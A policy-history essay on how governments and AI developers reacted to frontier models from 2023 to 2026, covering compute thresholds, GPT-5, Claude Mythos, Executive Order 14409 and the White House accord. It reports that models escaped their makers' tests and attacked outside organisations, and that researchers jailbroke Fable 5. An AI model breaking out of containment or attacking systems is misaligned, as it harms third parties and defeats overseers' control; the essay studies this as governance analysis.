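In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos give an example in which using 1,000 times more compute at inference improves performance about as much as using 100 times more in training. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, the level at which Biden's order required reports. Its training compute would still be well below the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵.

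Commentators noticed the problem almost at once. The week after o1-preview came out, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien* that he suspected neither it nor the smaller o1-mini had crossed the thresholds in Biden's order, the EU's AI Act or SB 1047. He was guessing, because OpenAI had not said how large the models were. The worry was older than o1. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already responded to a critic who thought compute thresholds might soon become obsolete.

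Pistillo and Villalobos proposed adding the excess inference compute to a model's training total. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation.

Both fixes would be hard to apply. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), and several organisations may run the same agent without knowing about one another. Ball objected that policing inference would require monitoring how everybody uses AI, which would invade privacy and push some use out of the government's sight.

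There were also reasons to leave the thresholds alone. Using long computation to avoid regulation is expensive because it adds to the cost of every answer. Ord noted that many techniques also stopped improving results after a certain point, though developers were making rapid progress on this problem.

Two years after o1, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none of them attached any duty to inference. A lack of tools only partly explains this. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems while they run, and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. But the tools mostly depend on the provider's cooperation, and none was adequate against a technically advanced state running a model for itself.

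A simpler reason is that the United States soon had few thresholds left to fix. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 less than two weeks after Ball's article, and Trump revoked Biden's order four months after o1-preview came out. The EU kept its threshold but could also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, so new legislation was less urgent.

### How Washington read GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the launch went badly. The software meant to send each question to the right version of the model broke, usage limits annoyed customers, and many people disliked the model's new personality. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*.

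Shortly afterwards David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the world might be in the "best case scenario for AI". He argued that leading models were converging on similar scores, and that predictions of catastrophic job losses were as overhyped as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, quoted Dave Kasten, whom many people in Washington asked about AI policy. Kasten was surprised by how many people who barely used AI wanted to know what would happen now that GPT-5 was "a failure". His account is anecdotal, but it fits the press coverage. Obsolete contrasted the mood with 2023, when a sense that AI was moving faster than expected helped make safety a prominent issue.

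Sacks and other sceptics were right that GPT-5 was a small step from the best models already on sale. It did worse than an Anthropic model on a test of software skill and failed to beat Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on grid puzzles. But companies were releasing models so often that small steps could still add up to fast progress.

Wildeford's *GPT-5* offered a better test because his model of past trends had predicted a specific time horizon of two hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured two hours and 17 minutes, below the central estimate but well within the interval.

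GPT-5's result alone could not rule out a modest slowdown. In April, o3's horizon was 94 minutes. Doubling every 185 days, as in 2024, would have raised that to about 144 minutes by GPT-5's release, while doubling every 135 days, as in early 2025, would have raised it to about 168. GPT-5's result was closer to the slower pace, but its margin of error easily covered both. Later models showed no such slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, five times GPT-5's horizon six months earlier. Even with the wide uncertainty around that estimate, progress had clearly not stalled.

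The name GPT-5 probably encouraged the mistake. People expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and overall it roughly did, but o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the gain. Wildeford thought OpenAI should have called o1 GPT-5, and Transformer suggested o3. A politician who judged progress by the change from one numbered model to the next would have missed most of it.

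Disappointment with GPT-5 cannot have caused the looser federal policy, because most of that policy came first. The White House published its Action Plan two weeks before GPT-5's release, and Mowshowitz pointed out that officials had already committed to winning market share for American chips and models. GPT-5 more likely gave them another argument for that policy. It may also have made later warnings less persuasive, though the record of those months does not show how much.

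### Companion chatbots drew a quick response

In the week after GPT-5's launch, Reuters reported that an internal policy at Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to Transformer, Senator Hawley announced a congressional investigation and demanded documents from Meta, and four other senators criticised the company. Meta said the examples were erroneous and removed them. Hawley's investigation did not depend on any new AI capability.

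Later that month, lawmakers and regulators paid more attention after a widely reported teenage suicide linked to conversations with a chatbot. In September, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley heard testimony from bereaved parents. On 13 October, California enacted SB 243, a companion-chatbot law with disclosure and self-harm rules similar to those other states passed in 2026.

Some of this work had begun earlier. Utah passed its law on mental health chatbots in March 2025, and California's legislature was already considering SB 243 before the August case. The new reports added urgency to existing proposals.

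Legislators also found it unusually easy to agree on children's online safety. At the September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal recalled that the Senate had voted 91 to 3 for a bill to protect children online. Legislators had spent years arguing about social media, so they had allies and draft language ready. No similar coalition existed for regulating a model's reasoning ability, and any victims of that ability were hypothetical.

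Even so, officials who did little about o3 or GPT-5 still acted on AI when they saw an identifiable harm and a company they could hold responsible. The Trump administration's December 2025 order against state AI laws also made an exception for child safety laws, so the administration did not object to every kind of AI regulation.

### Weighing the explanations

If officials had simply got used to impressive models, their reactions should have weakened with each release, whichever party was in power. The responses to o1 under Biden and to GPT-5 both fit this. Lack of access cannot explain why GPT-5 caused so little alarm, because it was available to everyone and gave a better model to the users who paid nothing, by Wildeford's estimate about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. But the response to o1 is weak evidence, because Biden had only four months left in office when o1-preview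 came out in autumn 2024, and his officials might not have had time for a new rule even if they had wanted one. Habituation is also a poor explanation for repealing old rules, since a government that has lost interest in a subject would normally leave them in place.

If the change of government caused the shift, we would expect a sudden break in January 2025, mostly confined to federal policy. Washington did reverse course within days, while state legislatures kept passing laws and the EU kept to its timetable. The change of government explains the revocation and the Action Plan better than any other cause. But because one election produced both, they are weak evidence about how governments generally respond to AI capability.

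Competition with China became a stronger argument for loosening rules after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. R1 got far more attention than its abilities warranted. Mowshowitz judged it well behind the best American models, and attributed the panic partly to a misleading story about its low cost and partly to a free app that showed users the model's reasoning. If fear of China drove policy, officials should have responded to R1 by helping American companies move faster, and the Action Plan fits that prediction. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, about a week before the panic, so the panic cannot explain the revocation. The panic's effect on later decisions is hard to separate from the new administration's own preferences.

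We would expect industry lobbying to weaken the most burdensome rules, however capable the models were. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, blamed "furious lobbying" for the bill's defeat, though he led an organisation that had wanted it to pass. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead that a threshold based on cost and computation could miss smaller but equally dangerous models, and did not mention o1. That objection was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which still used a very high compute threshold. The trade association for consumer technology had urged him to oppose SB 53 too, which suggests that companies could narrow a law more easily than stop it. Lobbying may well explain the form of California's law, but AI companies also lobbied in 2023, so it explains the change since then only if their influence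 grew.

The best explanation for Europe's muted reaction is that it was already putting rules in place. The EU had finished its AI Act before o1 appeared, and officials were turning the Act's duties for general-purpose models into detailed guidance. They published a code of practice in July 2025, and the duties began on 2 August, five days before GPT-5's release. A government in that position can respond to a better model by applying existing law. This does not explain the muted reaction of the US federal government, which revoked its main safety rule for advanced models and did not replace it with a comparable one.

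## Did the models of 2026 break the pattern?

The models of 2026 broke part of the pattern. The US government issued an executive order 56 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, even though almost nobody could use the model. After ChatGPT's launch, an order had taken 334 days. But the 2026 order required nothing of AI companies, and the strictest measure of that summer lasted only 18 days. By the autumn, governments were reacting mainly to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their makers' tests and hacked other organisations.

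### From the announcement to the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers, nearly all of them without human guidance. It described a few that maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

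Anthropic offered its chosen partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. It had also been discussing the model with US officials, so at least some of them knew about it before the public did, whereas officials and the public had found out about ChatGPT at the same time.

The announcement came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, thinks the label made it harder for the government to anticipate Mythos. Federal agencies now wanted the model despite the label. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion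 of the partner programme, according to Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*.

On 5 May, Politico reported that the White House was circulating a 16-page draft order that included a review of the most capable AI systems before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying a process to prove future AIs safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, so a similar rule for AI would have been very strict. By that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea. The same week, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic.

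President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that he cancelled the signing after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted", though it was already voluntary and set no penalties. It would have let companies show their most capable models to the government for up to 90 days before sharing them with others. Trump told reporters that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

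On 2 June he signed a version with 30 days in place of 90. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding, using classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as 30 days before general release. The difference matters because Mythos Preview went to partners and never to the public, so a review tied to general release would have missed it.

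The order rules out mandatory licensing or pre-approval of models, and its firm instructions are for the government itself. It gave departments 30 days to start strengthening the defences of their own computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies could coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

### The June directive and GPT-5.6

On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended its partner programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. A week later it launched Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, for wider use. Three days later, on 12 June, the government used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) gives this sequence.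 Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

This was an enforceable demand on an AI company, unlike anything in the June order. Its cause is disputed. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three explanations then in circulation: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, that the administration was escalating its quarrel with Anthropic, or that outside researchers had "jailbroken" the new model, getting it to ignore its safeguards.

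Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It replied that the technique exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. A jailbreak would also be just as dangerous if an American used it, and the directive did not bar Americans. This seems to favour the Korean explanation, but export controls are designed to restrict foreigners, and officials who wanted to stop the model quickly may simply have used the law they had. Froman points out that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

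The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the directive. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. In the meantime, the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer, and lost it within days.

OpenAI then released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, reportedly because the government asked. It announced a wide release in July after talks with officials. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that companies remembered the recent treatment of Fable and felt they had to keep the government happy. A count of binding measures would include no restriction on OpenAI, although the government had apparently delayed one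 of the company's main products.

### How strong is the link to Mythos?

The June order does not mention Mythos, so the claim that Mythos caused it is an inference. Hassett's remarks are the best direct evidence from an official. He spoke of "future AIs that also could potentially create vulnerabilities", and "also" implies that an existing AI had already raised the problem. He was speaking a month after Anthropic's announcement, so Mythos was the obvious candidate. Bailey calls Mythos the catalyst, though he adds that OpenAI had released a limited preview of a similar model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

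The order's contents support the same conclusion. The only test it sets for models is of hacking ability. Its clearinghouse does on a national scale what Anthropic's partners were doing with their own software, and giving trusted partners early access to protect critical infrastructure closely resembles how Anthropic released Mythos. A government worried about AI in general would probably have written a broader document. The official introduction mentions "new national security considerations", and *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the order followed heightened attention to the hacking abilities of the most advanced models.

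Mythos arguably changed very little. Lee wrote on 29 May, while the order was still on hold, that a disclosed capability had conflicted with the administration's dislike of regulation, and that the dislike had prevailed. Trump signed the order four days later, which disproves the strongest form of this claim. But Lee had asked whether Mythos would lead to a binding policy, and the order proves him right on that point because the review it seeks is voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, warned that the next models would be bigger threats than Mythos and that companies needed real oversight, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

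Others thought the order did too much. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called its voluntary character a fiction and expected officials to use it to gain more control over AI. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, told clients of his lobbying firm that Sacks had won a delay but ultimately lost, because Trump had signed "practically the same document". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists only two notable changes from the May draft: the shorter review period and a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. On this evidence, lobbying delayed the order by 12 days and cut its review period by two thirds, but changed little else.

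Rivalry with China was a reason both for and against restricting AI. In May, Trump cited it as a reason not to sign. In June, Chatham House saw anxiety about China's access to the best models as one of the pressures behind the sudden restrictions. Forecasters therefore can't assume that international competition always loosens AI rules.

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic could explain why officials treated the company harshly, but not why the June order covers every developer or why OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also held back its models. The quarrel matters more for the directive. If Anthropic was right that other companies' public models could find the same flaws, capability alone doesn't explain why the government stopped only Anthropic's models.

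Mythos therefore probably explains why there was an order in June and why it dealt with hacking. The order's terms were voluntary, as one would have expected from this administration before anyone had heard of the model.

### Comparing 2026 with 2023

The table sets the two American measures of June 2026 beside President Biden's order of October 2023.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
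|---|---|---|---|
| Days since the model it followed | 334 from ChatGPT, 230 from GPT-4 | 56 from Mythos Preview | 66 from Mythos Preview, 3 from Mythos 5 |
| Subject | Safety, work, consumer protection and more | Computer security | Foreigners' access to two models |
| Duty on AI companies | Report safety tests of very large future models | None | Anthropic had to cut off foreign users |
| Length in the Federal Register | 36 pages | 3 pages | – |
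| How long it lasted | Almost 15 months | Six months old in December 2026 | 18 days |

The government responded six times as fast in 2026 as it did after ChatGPT, but that ratio somewhat overstates the difference. GPT-4 probably did more than ChatGPT to shape Biden's order, and counting from GPT-4's release lowers the ratio to about four. Officials also knew about Mythos before 7 April, the date from which the 2026 response is measured. And the 2026 order, at three pages, was easier to write than Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which ran to 36 pages and covered many more subjects.

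The gap is smaller still when comparing the first enforceable actions. Italy's order that OpenAI stop processing Italians' data came 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, and the American directive came 66 days after Mythos Preview, so the second response was less than twice as fast. Even on that measure, there is no sign of the inattention that followed the reasoning models and agents of 2024 and 2025.

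Policy responses in 2026 were fast partly because of work done in 2023. The body that signed the May testing agreements began as one of the safety institutes announced around the Bletchley summit, and had been examining models ever since. If Britain and the United States had not been alarmed in 2023, the White House would have had to find testers and negotiate access to models first. Responses to successive models can therefore get faster even if officials are no more worried than before.

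The US government may have reacted more harshly to Fable 5 because it had earlier removed a milder rule. Biden's order required safety reports that would have covered whether testers could trick a model past its safeguards, but Trump abolished them. When the dispute over Fable 5 began, officials and companies had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was, and a source told Axios that such a scale might have made export controls unnecessary. That is one person's judgement, and the reporting duty might not have covered Fable 5, because it applied only to models trained with an enormous amount of computation.

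The June order covers less than Biden's but has a better trigger. The NSA's tests are meant to measure dangerous hacking ability directly, rather than using training computation as a stand-in, so it doesn't matter how the developer produced that ability. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Outsiders also can't check where the NSA has set the threshold, because the tests are classified.

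A future president could revoke this order just as Trump revoked Biden's, a precedent Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. But Bailey thinks the technical work tends to survive, because national security agencies need it whichever party is in office. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a similar point, describing the order as voluntary in form but noting how much "institutional architecture" it builds. The history of the safety institute supports them, although funding has been limited. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a budget of $15 million in mid-2026, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year for the work Trump's action plan had given it.

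New York's financial regulator also reacted to the new hacking abilities, although neither it nor most of the firms it supervises could have tried the models that had them. On 21 May, before Trump signed anything, it warned banks and other supervised firms that models which find flaws at unprecedented speed might soon be widely available, and told them to strengthen their defences in advance.

### The summer's break-ins and the autumn's promises

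In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Nobody had told the models to attack these outside organisations. Mythos had already shown what such a model could do if people misused it, and these cases showed that a model could also cause trouble while its own maker was testing it.

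The United States responded on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

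Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The accord's wording supports this reading, because the companies promised to keep their models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", which would have been an odd promise to put in a one-page document before the summer's break-ins. Basu also reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

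There was also public pressure. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reported that communities across the country were opposing new data centres five weeks before the midterm elections, and that 73% of people in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord's terms reflect this pressure less clearly than they reflect the break-ins. Trump made no concessions on data centres, where opposition was most organised, and repeated his support for building them rapidly. Voters' worries may well explain why he made the signing so public, with half an hour of questions on the White House driveway, but they don't seem to have led to any binding rule.

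Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that Trump then announced a task force on 4 October, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Eleven days later it adopted a charter, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it commissioned a study of three kinds of risk: attacks on computers and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and failure to keep models under control. The first had come up in the Mythos debate and the third in the break-ins, but the second had hardly figured in either, so the task force was already looking beyond the events that led to it.

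In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines for their promises. Each is to form its monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before any auditing is done.

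The European Union had firmer powers. Its AI Office gained the right to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. In October it demanded information from both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The case is the Act's first enforcement test, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

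On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month but might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but that the Act exempts research. Because the break-ins happened during testing, lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies. If the investigations go ahead, they will be the clearest case in 2026 of binding law applied to an AI company because of an incident. But the law itself came out of the politics of 2023, and if the break-ins had happened a year earlier, the office responsible would have had no power to enforce it.

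On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international compact to keep AI under human control. It is still a proposal, and it is more about future AI that improves itself than about what happened in the summer.

The table sorts these acts by their apparent trigger. The triggers overlapped, particularly by September, so the middle column gives the best-supported one for each act.

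| Act | Most likely trigger | Force |
|---|---|---|
| New testing agreements, May | Capability, as disclosed with Mythos | Voluntary |
| New York regulator's letter, May | Capability | Advice |
| Order 14409, June | Capability | Binds agencies, voluntary for developers |
| Export-control directive, June | Disputed: jailbreak, foreign access or the Pentagon quarrel | Binding on Anthropic for 18 days |
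| White House accord, September | Disclosed break-ins, with some public pressure | Voluntary |
| EU requests for information, October | Disclosed break-ins | Enforcement of an existing law |
| Audit deadlines, December | Follow-up to the accord | Voluntary |
| British proposal, November | Fear of losing control of future AI | None yet |

The break-ins did more visible harm than Mythos Preview, which had become known for helping people fix software. They also fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better, because they were sudden and harmed particular victims. But they did not bring a faster or tougher American response. The accord came between two and three months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, whereas the June order came eight weeks after Mythos, and both responses were voluntary for developers. This counts against the expectation that a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe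 that might persuade people that AI is dangerous, will bring strict rules by itself. However, the break-ins may have been too mild to count as a warning shot, and California's autumn laws on independent checks suggest that a different legislature could respond differently.

### Who had to notice

The reaction to Mythos shows that a government can move quickly without millions of people trying a model first. The public could not test Mythos for themselves as they had tested ChatGPT, but they had heard about the danger. Newspapers covered the model, and the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork told listeners in May that the administration's attitude to AI "just did not survive contact with reality".

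Measured capability cannot be the whole explanation either. The o1 model was also a large gain, but it led to hardly any new rules. Mythos was a larger jump by METR's measure, with a time horizon of over 16 hours, but officials also learned of its abilities in a very different way.

Anthropic, which built Mythos, warned about the model itself and was keeping it off the market. The warning to the Senate about o1 had come from one former insider, while OpenAI was selling the model and government testers found it mostly similar to earlier ones. Anthropic had some interest in making its product sound powerful, but others could check its claims. Mozilla reported that the Firefox team had fixed more security bugs in April with Mythos than in the previous 15 months combined, and a security official who doubted a benchmark score could examine those flaws directly.

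Officials also understood this danger unusually well. Governments have dealt with hackers for decades, and agencies such as the NSA know how useful a flaw in a major operating system is to an enemy. Government networks ran on the same software. Officials also had remedies, since their agencies routinely distribute fixes and coordinate the search for flaws. A model equally far ahead in persuasion, for example, might have alarmed them less, because it would have been unclear which agency should deal with it and there would have been no patch to issue.

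This fits Kingdon's account better than Slovic's. In Kingdon's, a problem needs a workable solution before it leads to policy, while in Slovic's, unfamiliar dangers cause the most alarm. Hacking was a familiar danger, although an AI that could do it so well was new.

Elite salience is therefore a good candidate for the missing step between capability and policy. On this view, Mythos mattered because a few hundred people in security agencies, banks and the White House suddenly regarded it as urgent. But capability, novelty and elite salience all rose together on 7 April, so a forecaster can't tell from this case alone which of them caused the policy response.

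GPT-5.6 offers a little more evidence. It came out without the drama of Mythos, yet officials still wanted a limited release first. This may mean that once officials are watching for a particular ability, the next model that has it gets their attention without a spectacle. But the government had just finished a very public fight over Fable 5, and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate.

The June order could eventually provide a cleaner test. If the NSA's classified tests identify models that nobody in Washington is talking about, and developers hand those models over, then the official response will depend on measured capability and little on attention. If only models that are already famous get reviewed, attention will still determine which abilities the government examines.

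## Did developers respond to the same signals as governments?

Developers responded to some of the same signals as governments. ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google within weeks, before most governments reacted, but Google feared for its search business and responded by building chatbots faster. When AI companies have become more careful, they have usually cited what their models could do in tests, even in 2025, when the US government was removing rules. Since the summer of 2026, incidents have also made them more careful.

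### The race after ChatGPT

Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google's search engine had been the main way into the internet for more than 20 years, but people might prefer a program that answered their questions in plain sentences. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved some teams onto AI products, according to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022). Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the company also asked its founders for help.

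Google already had language models of its own, so a new technical ability probably wasn't what alarmed it. In 2022 it had fired an engineer who published a conversation in which one of these models, LaMDA, claimed to be conscious. Fortune (2023) explained in February that Microsoft was keener than Google to use such models because a program that drafts text and slides would improve the workplace software Microsoft sells, while the benefits to Google were less clear.

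Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that month. It was already OpenAI's partner, so ChatGPT's success may only have sped up existing plans. The evidence about Google is stronger. In April, Fortune (2023) described Google's shock at a report that Samsung might make Bing, until recently "more of a punch line than anything else", the default search engine on its phones. Google would have lost a contract worth $3 billion a year.

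Google introduced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 with an advertisement in which Bard got a fact wrong. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, later told Wired that the company had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz.

Test scores played a larger part in December 2025, when OpenAI had a code red of its own. Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025) linked the alarm to Google's strengthening position. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would soon release a reasoning model that beat Google's Gemini 3 in internal tests, but Goldman (2025) reported that he still wanted major improvements to the experience of using ChatGPT. His continued concern despite the better test results suggests that scores alone did not cause the alarm.

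### How a safety threshold works

An *if-then commitment* is a company's promise to adopt stated safeguards if a model turns out to have a stated capability. It is like a town's promise to install traffic lights at a junction once 1,000 cars an hour pass through it. The company publishes in advance which capabilities it will respond to and how.

The companies adopted these commitments when political pressure was strong. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, between the White House commitments and the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

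Competition for staff may also have helped spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. Amodei runs Anthropic and has reason to favor this account, but it would explain how a safety practice can spread without public demand.

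Whatever led companies to adopt the frameworks, the thresholds in them refer to capability. One Anthropic threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or using such a weapon, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic must then apply stricter protections, called ASL-3, and must also apply them if it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

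Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get these protections. In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. People without the model scored 25% on average, and people with it scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every participant made critical errors.

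The table compares this result with four others that Anthropic published in the model's system card, a report on its testing.

| Test | Where Anthropic drew the line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% indicates it | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | the same | 72% |
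| Virology questions with images | the experts' average of 22.1% | above the line, like the model before it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | as good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | better than experts on 17 |

In the planning trial, Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 line, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the danger. That caution was sensible because the groups were so small. Anthropic gives both average scores as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the uncertainty in each average, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, which extends well past both lines. The other tests gave conflicting results, and some of the outside experts who examined Opus 4 said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

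Anthropic therefore released the model with additional language models that monitor its conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers. Because the weights are such a large file, a thief would need a long time to get them out, which would give Anthropic time to notice.

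But Anthropic had not waited for the test results. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below the threshold but had improved on some weapons-related tasks. After releasing it, the company decided to apply the stricter protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It was therefore responding partly to a forecast of capability. This had a practical advantage because these safeguards take time to build, and a company that waits for a bad result has to build them after the model is finished.

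### A rating that few people noticed

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. Under its framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but that it treated the agent as High as a precaution.

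The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. But on 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent did no better. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with the agent and found that its knowledge approached a specialist's. They thought that an inexperienced person would still need laboratory skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

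OpenAI's main reason was that small gains had added up. Its earlier models were already close to High, and the company believed that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together push a model past the threshold. Small, frequent improvements also made progress so hard for the public and politicians to see. Users compare a new model with the last one, but OpenAI's framework uses a fixed standard, so a long series of small steps can trigger the company's safeguards without any one of them seeming important to anybody else.

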